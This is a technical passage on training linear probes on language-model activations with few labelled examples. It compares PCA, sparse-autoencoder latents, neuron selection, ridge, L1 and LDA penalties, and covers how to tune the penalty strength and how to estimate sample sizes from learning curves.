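When there are fewer labelled examples than activation dimensions, PCA protects against overfitting only if it keeps far fewer components than there are examples. Suppose a researcher fits PCA on 300 labelled examples and keeps all 299 components. With the same ridge penalty and the components on their original scale, the probe makes exactly the same predictions as it would on the full activations. This is because a ridge-penalised probe never puts weight on a direction in which the training activations don't vary, since that would increase the penalty without reducing the loss.

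In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect answers that the retrieved source documents don't support. They used 15,090 labelled answers, with 2,048 to 5,120 features from one middle layer. Although there were about three to seven times as many examples as features, the probes' AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher in training than in testing. Projecting the features onto 512 components reduced the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013.

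A smaller gap between training and test scores does not by itself mean a better probe, since a probe that scores 0.6 on both has no gap. Rathmayr and colleagues found that tuning C on the full activations gave marginally better test scores than PCA with the default C = 1. With 15,090 examples, that default means a λ of only 0.00007, which helps explain why the unprojected probes overfitted. They concluded that PCA and a tuned penalty are substitutes, and chose PCA because it needed no search for C. They used test scores to choose 512 components, but 256 components scored within 0.007 of that.

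The share of variance that the components retain is a poor measure of how much of the signal they retain. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined the activations at three token positions into 10,752 features and reduced them to 128 components, which kept 52.7% of the variance. The rest might have contained no useful signal or a lot of it, and the only way to find out would be to compare results with more components. *H-Probes* (2026) made such a comparison for probes that recover hierarchical structure, and found that the probes' correlation with the true structure rose substantially between 10 and 50 components.

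*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that keeping only 64 components changed the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by less than one percentage point, and cites this to justify using 64 components for logistic regression too. The result may not carry over, because low-variance directions contribute little to a difference-of-means score, whereas logistic regression can give them large weights if they separate the classes well.

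PCA needs no labels, so a researcher can fit it on any amount of unlabelled text. Njaradi and colleagues did this with passages from the Pile, a collection of text used for pretraining, and also fitted PCA on the labelled examples. With 100 labelled examples, PCA can find at most 99 directions, and chance affects all of them. Fitting it on thousands of unlabelled texts gives more stable directions, although the directions with the most variance in general text may not matter most for a particular label.

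### Why selected SAE latents have not helped

SAE latents seemed promising for training probes with few labels. If one latent represents spam, a probe could put all its weight on that latent instead of learning thousands of weights from a few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks ranging from identifying basketball players to judging grammar. Most experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

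The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. The SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The baselines were five methods trained on the original activations: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, unpenalised logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks. Each method had ten candidate settings.

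To imitate someone who can't see the test labels, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUROC for each dataset and recorded its test AUROC. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference shows how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the standard methods. With more than 128 examples, they used a fifth for validation. They used six-fold cross-validation with 13 to 128 examples and held out two at a time with 4 to 12. With two or three, they could only use training scores.

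When Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on up to 1,024 examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any of 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024, and they didn't help when one class was rare. In the tests with deliberately wrong training labels, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better on average. They got the same results for all these conditions on Llama-3.1-8B.

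One likely reason is that a ridge penalty already stops a probe from making much use of most directions, so having fewer weights helps less than it seems. Another is that selecting a few latents discards signal, since performance rose with the number of selected latents on almost every dataset. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar loss in artificial activations built from known features, which are the ideal case for an SAE. The best SAE reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88 at detecting those features, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression on the activations. The regression had two million examples, so the gap reflects information missing from the latents rather than a shortage of labels.

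With very few labels, choosing the latents is unreliable. With five positive and five negative examples, a latent that is active on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on all five positives and none of the negatives. Among 5,000 such latents, about five would separate the classes perfectly by chance. Repeating the selection inside each training fold keeps it from inflating the cross-validation score, but doesn't make the selection more reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that probes on selected latents remained accurate even when core parts of the SAE were random and untrained, and attributed this partly to chance matches among tens of thousands of latents.

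Small validation sets also make it hard to tell which method is best. At the smallest training sizes, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. They therefore often selected it at those sizes even though it was no better on test examples.

In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on eight datasets, logistic regression on the original activations generally coped better with distribution shift than SAE probes did. The shifts included translating prompts and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes could have an advantage here if a latent for a concept responded to it in any form, but some latents are narrower than that. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it represented the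 English expression and did not respond to the French one at all.

They also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task and tried removing the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another. The shift had lowered it by much more, so misleading latents were only a small part of the problem.

Earlier research used latents from every token in the text and reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used every token on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed standard probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could also use every token, through a learned weighted average. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from giving only the SAE probes every token.

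Newer SAEs have improved probes little. Kantamneni and colleagues found a small, statistically insignificant improvement across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) repeated the experiments on the 113 datasets with a more recent design and found only a marginal gain over older SAEs. A larger dictionary doesn't seem to help either. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results from an SAE with about 262,000 latents than from one with 16,384.

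Using very few latents did help in one case. CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, contains many questionable labels. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, a classifier using one latent agreed with the language models more often than a probe using 128 latents, which agreed more often than logistic regression on the activations. A classifier with a single latent has too little flexibility to learn the labelling errors. But on the whole sample, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

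### Selecting individual neurons

Someone without an SAE can instead select individual coordinates of the activations, often called neurons. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* did this for six models, joining the activations from all layers of each. It trained a probe with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and adjusted the penalty's strength until between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons had nonzero weights. It then trained a new ridge-penalised probe on those neurons alone. For comparison, it trained probes on 30 random sets of the same number of neurons.

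About ten selected neurons were enough to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fairly well. Randomly chosen sets also did much better than chance, and the advantage of selection shrank as the sets grew towards 0.5% of all neurons, or about 160 to 750. This suggests that many neurons carry overlapping information about grammaticality. This overlap would explain why a probe on 100,000 joined features can behave as if it had far fewer.

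The selected neurons came from many layers, especially the last. But the training set had tens of thousands of sentences, so the experiment does not show that an L1 penalty can find the right neurons with 100 labels. Some neurons would match the labels by chance, just as some SAE latents do. A random set avoids this selection error because it is chosen without the labels, and it is a good baseline for any method meant to find the important features.

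### A rule for choosing

With a few dozen labels, the best choice is one layer near the middle of the model, chosen before looking at any scores, and a ridge penalty. You can't reliably choose between inputs with so few labels. For example, an AUROC from one positive and one negative held-out example can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Middle layers are a sensible default because they did well on quite different tasks. In six models, the best layers for grammaticality were between 31% and 63% of the way through. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best results at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and, narrowly, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The middle layer also beat the last layer in four of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested.

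Researchers with several hundred labels or more can usefully compare a few single layers with all layers joined, using cross-validation within the training data and tuning the penalty separately for each input. Joined layers are preferable only if they score clearly higher. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that picking the best of 12 layers on the same data used for scoring raised the score by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Sun and colleagues gained only slightly more, 0.024 to 0.033, from joining layers.

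Logistic regression on the original activations is a strong default for accuracy. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, it had the highest test AUROC more often than any other standard method when data was ample. PCA is a reasonable alternative if tuning a penalty is inconvenient and there are many more examples than components.

SAE latents are more useful for finding out what a probe relies on. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation. They then found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When they ran the ordinary logistic probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it scored highest, they saw that it had learned to use punctuation too.

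## Choosing the type and strength of regularisation

Once the input is chosen, the main protection against overfitting is to limit the size of the probe's weights. A ridge penalty is usually enough, but its strength, λ, needs tuning. Across six language models, Gao and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on average by choosing λ on validation data instead of using a fixed value. Early stopping, the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis are closely related to ridge. An L1 penalty works differently and suits another kind of input.

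### How ridge and early stopping limit the fit

A least-squares probe fitted to labels of +1 and −1 shows most clearly what each method does. Take a principal direction along which the activations have variance s. As described earlier, ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would put on that direction. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights and takes t steps of size η reaches a fraction

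1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ

so it fits strong directions early and weak ones much later. The difference-of-means probe keeps a fraction proportional to s itself. The table compares the three for λ = 0.1 and for 1,000 steps of size 0.01. The last column is scaled so that the strongest direction keeps all of its weight.

| Variance along the direction (s) | Ridge | Early stopping | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
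| 10 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 63% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% | 0.1% |

Early stopping behaves much like ridge with λ = 1/(ηt), which is 0.1 here. Both keep the probe from putting large weights on weak directions, which it would need to do to fit noise. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) argues that for two Gaussian classes, stopping at the right time performs about as well in the worst case as any method can.

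Ridge is easier to reproduce than early stopping because its solution depends only on the data and λ, while the effect of early stopping also depends on the optimiser, step size and starting weights. The formula doesn't apply to L-BFGS, scikit-learn's default solver for logistic regression, because L-BFGS uses curvature to move much faster along weak directions than gradient descent. Early stopping can also happen by accident. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, 16 of 20 fits at one layer reached the iteration limit before converging.

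### A very strong ridge penalty gives the difference of means

At the minimum of the penalised logistic loss, the slope with respect to w is zero, which means that

λw = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. The weights are therefore a sum of the training activations in which badly classified examples count most.

As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero and the probabilities come to depend only on the offset, which has no penalty. The offset settles where every example gets a probability of being positive equal to the share of positives, n₊/n. Then 1 − pᵢ is n₋/n for every positive example and n₊/n for every negative one, and the sum becomes

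λw → (n₊n₋/n²)(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means. The direction is exactly the difference of means, even if the classes are unequal in size.

On standardised features, this limit is the difference between the class means of the standardised features. In the original units, this means dividing each coordinate of the difference in class means by that feature's variance, which is why standardising helped so much in the earlier example with an outlier coordinate.

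With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, a very strong penalty gives every example a probability of about 0.6% of being positive, so a 50% threshold labels everything negative. The probe may still rank the examples very well, but accuracy at that threshold won't show it. Anyone tuning λ on unequal classes should therefore compare AUROC or set a new threshold for each λ.

### When the strongest penalty is the best

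In *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) studied two Gaussian classes whose noise has the same variance in every direction. Like Thrampoulidis and colleagues, they found that no method can beat the difference of means when the classes are balanced. They also found that the best ridge penalty in this case is infinitely strong, whatever the ratio of examples to features.

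A strong penalty makes sense when the true variance is the same in every direction, because the probe then only needs to learn the class means. A weaker penalty lets the sample covariance influence the probe, which is misleading when features outnumber examples. For example, a sample of 2,000 activations with 5,000 features has no variation in at least 3,000 directions, even though the true variance is the same in all 5,000.

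The result depends on the classes being balanced. If they are not, averaging the activations after multiplying each by its label is still optimal, provided the offset is set separately. But if the probe also learns its offset, the best penalty is finite, partly because a probe with a very strong penalty classifies everything as the larger class.

The difference of means also relies on the noise having equal spread in all directions. Suppose two features each shift up by 1 for positives and down by 1 for negatives, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The difference of means weights both features equally and classifies 65% of examples correctly. Dividing each weight by the feature's noise variance raises this to 85%, and standardising the features before taking the difference does almost as well.

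Standardising does not help with correlated noise. Suppose two classes differ only in the mean of the first of two features, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The difference of means uses only the first feature and is right 84% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the second feature removes most of the noise and raises accuracy to 99%, although the second feature by itself carries no information about the label. A probe with a finite penalty can learn this subtraction.

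Finally, the spread can differ between examples. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, gave each example its own noise variance Δ, so that some activations lay much further from their class mean than others. The overall covariance was still equal in every direction, yet the best λ became finite even for balanced classes, and it varied with n/d. Their equations for least squares show why. Each training example contributes to the weights in proportion to its remaining error, multiplied by

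1 / (1 + vΔ)

where v is a number that falls to zero as λ grows. A finite penalty therefore gives noisy examples less influence, while an infinite one counts them all equally. Real activations could well be uneven in this way, for instance if averages over short texts are noisier than averages over long ones.

### Linear discriminant analysis with a shrunken covariance

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for unequal spread explicitly. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. With fewer examples than features, the sample covariance S has no inverse, so one mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix:

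w = [(1 − θ)S + θtI]⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋)

Here t is the within-class variance averaged over features, and θ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage. Setting θ = 1 gives the difference-of-means probe, and θ = 0 gives ordinary LDA.

Any θ between 0 and 1 gives the same direction as a ridge-penalised least-squares probe with λ = θt/(1 − θ). For t = 1, θ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and θ = 0.9 to λ = 9. A logistic probe gives nearly the same direction when its scores are small, but with 4λ in place of λ in the formula, because the log loss curves less sharply than the squared error.

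LDA is still useful because it estimates the class means separately from the covariance, and only the positive mean has to come from the positive examples. If both classes have similar spread, a researcher with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives can estimate the covariance almost entirely from the negatives. A formula by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf also sets θ from the training activations without validation data, and scikit-learn applies it when the user chooses automatic shrinkage. However, the formula is designed to make the covariance matrix accurate, which may not give the most accurate probe.

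Least squares and LDA can do worse than logistic regression when the classes are not two separate clusters. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) analyses labels that depend on which side of a hidden hyperplane an activation lies on. With a well-chosen ridge penalty, logistic regression came very close to the lowest possible error, while least squares stayed far from it even with its best penalty.

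### When L1 needs far fewer examples

An L1 penalty replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values:

L(w, b) = average log loss + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Ridge pulls large weights strongly towards zero but barely affects small ones, so it makes weights small but almost never zero. With L1, the pull is the same whatever the weight's size, so a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would lower the average log loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

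Ridge and L1 are simplest to compare in least squares. Suppose three uncorrelated features with unit variance have unpenalised weights of 3, 0.5 and −0.2. With λ = 1 and a loss equal to half the squared error, ridge halves the weights to 1.5, 0.25 and −0.1. L1 moves each weight towards zero by 1, stopping if it reaches zero, which leaves 2, 0 and 0.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that if a few features are enough to predict the label well, the number of examples that L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Ng also proved that for some problems, ridge (L2) needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of features, even though the label depends only on whether a single feature exceeds a threshold.

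Ng also ran simulations with 100 training examples, using 30% of them to choose the penalty. When only one feature was relevant, L1's error stayed very low even with 1,000 features in total, while ridge's error rapidly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant features grew. L1 also did clearly better when three features were relevant, and when every feature mattered but each mattered half as much as the one before.

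The two-class model used in earlier sections shows where the logarithm comes from. With 50,000 features, 2,000 examples and ‖μ‖ = 2, the difference-of-means probe is right 77% of the time. If the whole signal lies in one feature, then with only 20 examples that feature's estimated shift is about 2, and the largest of the 49,999 chance shifts is about 1. A probe that keeps only the feature with the largest estimated shift would therefore nearly always pick the right one and reach 97.7% accuracy. Irrelevant features do little harm here because the largest chance shift grows slowly with the number of features, roughly as √(log d).

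If the same signal is spread evenly over all 50,000 features, each one shifts by 0.009, while the chance shifts have a standard deviation of 0.022 even with 2,000 examples. No method could identify which features matter, and selecting a few would discard nearly all the signal.

Which case applies depends on the basis, that is, on which directions serve as the coordinates. If one rotates all the training and test activations in the same way, a ridge probe makes exactly the same predictions as before. A rotation can turn a signal in one feature into a signal spread over all of them, so ridge can't do better on the first problem than on the second. L1 has no such symmetry. A direction of length 1 has absolute weights that sum to 1 if it lies along a single neuron, but to 64 if it is spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, so L1 penalises the second direction 64 times as much. (Standardising makes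 ridge depend on the basis too, but only through the features' variances.)

L1 is a poor default for raw activations because there is little reason to expect a concept to align with a single neuron, and the grammaticality probes in the previous section did fairly well even on random sets of neurons. SAE latents are a more natural input for L1, since an SAE is trained to represent each activation with few latents. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found no gain from probes on selected latents.

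Ng's lower bound is also a worst-case result, so ridge may still work when features outnumber examples. Ng notes that a support vector machine's performance depends on the margin relative to the diameter of the data. Irrelevant features increase the diameter but leave the margin unchanged. As the section on perfectly fitted probes showed, many extra features do little damage if the signal lies in the directions where activations vary most.

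### How much tuning helps on real activations

Gao and colleagues' RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe) is an ordinary ridge-penalised logistic probe with a carefully tuned λ. They tested it on every layer of six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets covered film-review sentiment, statements about cities, common claims, factual statements from CounterFact, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. They repeated each test on five random splits.

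At each layer, they tried 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, which is the same as raising C from 0.0001 to 100. They started with the strongest penalty and switched to a weaker one only if its validation accuracy was higher, so ties went to the stronger penalty. After the final refit, they divided each weight by its feature's standard deviation to express the direction in the activation's original units.

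The tuned probe averaged 81.9% accuracy across layers, models and datasets, 3.5 points above the same probe with C = 1 and 7.2 points above the difference of means. When each method used the layer with its best validation accuracy, the tuned probe reached 86.6%, with leads of 3.1 and 4.0 points. A poorly chosen method therefore loses less accuracy at a good layer, especially if that method is the difference of means.

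The comparison with C = 1 is cleaner because only λ differs. Gao and colleagues computed the difference of means on raw activations and put the boundary halfway between the class means, so part of that gap may come from standardisation or the threshold.

The benefit of tuning also varied a lot between datasets. The table gives the accuracy at the selected layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Tuned λ | C = 1 | Difference of means |
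|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99.5% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Film-review sentiment | 94.2% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 93.4% | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| CounterFact | 88.6% | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| Hate speech | 77.0% | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| Common claims | 73.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Tuning made almost no difference on datasets where the probe was nearly always right, but gained six or seven points on the two hardest datasets. On those two, even the difference of means did better than a probe with C = 1. One would expect this if the hard datasets have noisier labels or activations, since a weak penalty lets the probe fit that noise.

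More complicated methods did not beat the tuned probe. At the selected layer, the probe scored 1.75 points higher than a method that averages many probe directions and 0.28 points higher than xRFM, a nonlinear method. Averaged over layers, the probe and xRFM were level.

The main benchmark split the data by rows, so statements about the same subject could appear on both sides. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a CounterFact subject together, the tuned probe's lead over xRFM fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. Surprisingly, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8% for the tuned probe and from 82.3% to 85.8% for xRFM. This is probably because CounterFact contains true and false statements about the same subject, and splitting such a pair pulls the probe towards the wrong answer on the held-out half, as with the contrast pairs discussed earlier.

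### Stability of the direction

Steering uses the probe's direction, so Gao and colleagues also measured how much the direction changes with the training data. For three of the models, they dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, chose λ again, refitted the probe and repeated this 20 times. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the 20 directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical up to sign.

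The median stability over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with a fixed penalty. Tuning improved stability in 15 of the 18 combinations. The difference of means was the most stable method, at 0.99, and xRFM was the least stable, at 0.70.

These values overstate how stable the directions are, because any two of the reduced samples share about 80% of their examples. Even with random labels, the difference-of-means directions from two such samples would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in high dimensions, so a value of 0.81 is not reassuring. Directions from two independent datasets would agree less. The difference of means was also the least accurate method despite being the most stable, so stability does not show that a direction is correct.

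A theoretical model in the same work explains why accuracy and stability tend to improve together. It assumes Gaussian features of equal variance and labels that follow a logistic model with a true direction. One can split the learned weight vector into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length e at right angles to it, which is noise. Then

cosine with the true direction = a / √(a² + e²)

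cosine between probes from two independent samples ≈ a² / (a² + e²)

accuracy = E[σ(κZ)Φ(aZ/e) + σ(−κZ)Φ(−aZ/e)]

where Z is a standard normal variable and κ is the standard deviation of the true log-odds. All three depend on the training method only through the ratio a/e. Doubling every weight changes none of them. The strength of the penalty matters because it changes the ratio, and three equations in three unknowns give the values of a and e for any n/d, λ and κ.

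For κ = 2, the best possible accuracy is 78%. A probe with a = e would reach 68%, and two such probes trained on separate data would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. A probe can therefore be useful for classification even when half of its squared length is noise. The squared length of the difference-of-means probe in the earlier two-class model divides in the same way, with a² = ‖μ‖² and e² = d/n. With 5,000 features and 2,000 examples, that probe is 94% accurate, but two such probes trained on separate samples would have a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

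In a small steering test on film-review prompts, a language-model judge rated the target sentiment at 2.9 out of 10 with the tuned probe's direction, 2.1 with the averaged direction and 1.7 without steering. Output quality was about the same for both directions. These results cover 160 of 300 cases because the rest lacked a valid output in at least one condition.

### Does accuracy on real activations follow n/d?

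According to the theory, accuracy depends on the number of examples only through the ratio n/d. Gao and colleagues tested the theory on 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. For each, they trained probes on six fractions of the data, estimated a and e from the probes' scores, and put these estimates into the formula to predict accuracy. Predicted and measured accuracy had a median rank correlation of 0.86 (range 0.60 to 1.00) and a median ordinary correlation of 0.90.

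This is weaker support for the theory than it seems. Each comparison kept the number of features d fixed, so the test can't distinguish an effect of n/d from an effect of n alone. Gao and colleagues also reported the value of λ that gave the highest rank correlation in each case, which inflates the result when there are only six points. And because a and e came from trained probes, the test shows that the formula can roughly predict a probe's accuracy from its alignment, but not that n/d predicts the alignment. A better test would compare models of different widths at the same n/d.

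The ratio n/d is also probably not enough on its own. Real activations have very unequal variances, so the earlier formulas depend on the whole covariance spectrum and on which directions carry the signal. The theory is more useful for explaining why tuning λ can help than for predicting how many labels a given probe needs.

### Why library defaults are often too weak

In scikit-learn, using a ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance C. The score of an activation x then has variance C‖x‖². For standardised features, ‖x‖² averages d, the number of features, so with C = 1 the variance of the score is d on average.

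With ten features and the default C = 1, the assumed scores have a standard deviation of about 3, which is reasonable for log-odds. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is 64. A score of 64 means odds of more than 10²⁷ to 1, so the default barely restricts the probe, because it amounts to assuming that the probe can classify almost every example with near certainty.

A better starting value is

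C = 4/d

which gives scores a standard deviation of 2. For 4,096 standardised features, this is about 0.001. For the smallest model in the tool-use study by Sun and colleagues, with 59,392 features, it is 0.00007, close to the 0.0001 that worked well there. For features that are centred but not standardised, the average of ‖x‖² over the training examples replaces d. The rule is only a guess at the right order of magnitude, and it ignores how much signal the layer contains.

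Researchers still often use the default regularisation strength without tuning it. Kavuri and colleagues used the default C = 1 for their misconception probes, which had thousands of features and only 565 examples, so the activations may contain more information about misconceptions than the reported scores suggest.

### A recipe for tuning

The following procedure suits a logistic probe with at least a few dozen examples of each class:

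1. Standardise each feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training examples. Features that never vary in training can keep a scale of 1.
2. Try values of C from a thousand times below 4/d to a thousand times above it. One value per factor of ten gives seven fits, and two per factor of ten are plenty.
3. Score each value by cross-validation within the training data, keeping groups together. Use AUROC if the probe will rank examples or if the classes are unequal.
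4. If the best value lies at either end of the grid, extend the grid and repeat. At the strong end, compare the result with the difference of means on standardised features, which is the limit.
5. Among values that score about equally well, take the strongest penalty.
6. Refit on all the examples outside the test set, with the same C.

The fourth step catches a common mistake, which is searching a range that ends too soon. Gao and colleagues used a range that ends at C = 0.0001, the value that gave Sun and colleagues their best results on larger inputs. On such an input, a search over that range could pick its last value without showing whether a stronger penalty would do better.

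Whether two penalties perform "about equally well" can be judged from the examples on which their probes disagree. If the penalties are compared on 100 held-out examples and exactly one of the two probes is right on 6 of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √6/100, or 2.4 percentage points, so a two-point lead is little evidence that one penalty is better. A popular rule chooses the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. This can select too strong a penalty if one uses the standard error of the score itself, which is about 4 points here for an accuracy of 80%. The standard error of the difference is smaller because both probes tend to fail on the same examples.

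When two penalties perform almost equally well, choosing the stronger one loses little accuracy and gives smaller weights and less extreme probabilities. In the experiments on stability, a tuned penalty usually gave a steadier direction than a weak fixed one.

The last step keeps C constant because the best λ generally falls as the number of examples grows. For ridge regression with independent features of unit variance, the best value is

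λ = σ²d / (n‖β‖²)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and β the true weights. Twice as many examples call for half the λ, and since λ = 1/(nC), this happens automatically if C stays the same. Someone whose code averages the loss has to rescale by hand. If λ = 0.5 was best with 640 training examples, the refit on 800 should use 0.5 × 640/800 = 0.4. Gao and colleagues apply this correction. After five-fold cross-validation, the factor is also 0.8.

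### Too few positives to validate

With five positive examples, tuning the penalty is mostly guesswork. An AUROC of 0.9 measured on five positives and many negatives has a standard error of roughly 0.07, while the AUROCs of the penalties that Sun and colleagues compared typically differed by 0.03 or less. Scoring every penalty on the same five examples cancels some of the error, but rarely enough to identify the best penalty reliably.

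It is better to choose the method in advance. The difference of means on standardised features has nothing to tune and is the safest choice when there are only a few positives, but it can't correct for correlated noise. LDA with automatic shrinkage can correct for it, and also makes good use of plentiful negatives. A logistic probe with C near 4/d is a third option.

A researcher can also tune the penalty on a related task with plenty of labels. For example, someone looking for a rare kind of deception could tune it on ordinary false statements, using the same layer of the same model and only as many positives as the real task has. Matching the number of positives matters because a penalty tuned on thousands may be too weak for five.

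Software often has an option to give both classes equal total weight. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then counts 175 times as much as each negative. This moves the offset towards a more useful threshold, but it also makes the probe fit the ten noisy positives more closely, which a stronger penalty can counteract. If only the ranking matters, it is simpler to leave the classes unweighted and choose the threshold from the scores of held-out negatives. This can set a false-positive rate of 1% without using any positive examples.

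## Estimating how many labelled examples are needed

In the two-class model from earlier sections, the number of labelled examples a probe needs depends mainly on how far the label shifts the activations. To classify 90% of new examples correctly, a difference-of-means probe on 4,096 features needs about 4,900 training examples if the signal strength ‖μ‖ is 1.5, 710 if it is 2, 100 if it is 3 and 30 if it is 4. Rules such as "ten examples per feature" are therefore of little use. The variances also matter. In the earlier example with 50,000 features of very unequal variance, 20 examples were enough because the signal lay in the strongest direction.

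The same spread appears in real data. *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty* compared predictors built from gene measurements on breast tumours. The predictor of oestrogen-receptor status stopped improving at 80 to 100 training samples. The predictor of response to chemotherapy, a harder task, was still improving at 220, the largest size tested. A new task's signal strength isn't known in advance, so the usual approach is to label a first batch and see how fast the score rises as examples are added.

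### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out score against its number of training examples. You can draw one by setting the test groups aside, shuffling the rest, and training on the first 10 examples, then the first 20, 40, 80 and so on until the labels run out. Because each training set contains the one before it, an unrepresentative early example affects neighbouring points similarly, which makes the differences between them less noisy. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, also suggest spacing the training set sizes logarithmically.

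Each training size needs several random draws, because two random sets of ten examples can give very different probes. Checkervarty drew eight sets at each size, *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* used ten, and *scClassify*, a study of cell types, used twenty. The spread between draws understates the uncertainty at the largest sizes, because two random draws of 590 examples from a pool of 600 share about 98% of their examples.

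A penalty tuned on the full dataset is usually too weak for 20 examples, which lowers the left end of the curve and makes extra data look more valuable than it is. Viering and Loog therefore recommend retuning the probe's settings inside every training set. Below a few dozen examples, the starting value C = 4/d can replace tuning.

With grouped data, each step along the learning curve should add whole groups to the training set. In the earlier example of 200 texts with ten paraphrases each, a random sample of 600 paraphrases already covers about 97% of the texts, so the curve flattens even though 200 new texts might help a lot.

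More data can make a probe worse, as in the earlier least-squares example near n = d, but this appears to be uncommon. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes linear support vector machines trained on 72 datasets. With unscaled features, 5.6% of their curves got worse with more data or did not flatten steadily, compared with 1.4% with standardised features.

### From a curve to a stopping point

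To predict the score at sizes beyond the labelled data, one fits a formula that levels off. The most common is a power law with an offset,

A(n) = U − a·n^(−b)

where A(n) is the score with n examples and U is the level it approaches. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* fits an inverse power law to the first points of a curve and reads off the size needed for a target score. Under this formula, each doubling adds a fixed fraction of what the last one added, so it is easy to extrapolate by hand. If the AUROC is 0.80 with 50 examples, 0.85 with 100 and 0.88 with 200, the gains are 0.05 and 0.03, a ratio of 0.6. Further doublings should then add 0.018, 0.011 and so on, for a final level of 0.925.

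Such forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the last score had been 0.87 instead of 0.88, the same calculation would give a final level of 0.883. The forecasts also depend on the choice of formula. Viering and Loog found that power laws often fit well, but in one of the studies they reviewed, an exponential curve fitted best on 64 datasets and a power law on only 13. *scClassify* fitted small and large samples separately because a single power law fitted poorly in some cases.

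Checkervarty fitted a different saturating curve,

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, k sets the steepness and m is the half-gain size. With m examples, the probe has made half of its total gain from L to U. Take two probes that both start at 0.50 and approach 0.95 with k = 1, one with a half-gain size of 20 and the other with 160.

| Half-gain size | n = 20 | n = 80 | n = 160 | n = 320 | n = 640 |
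|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 160 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

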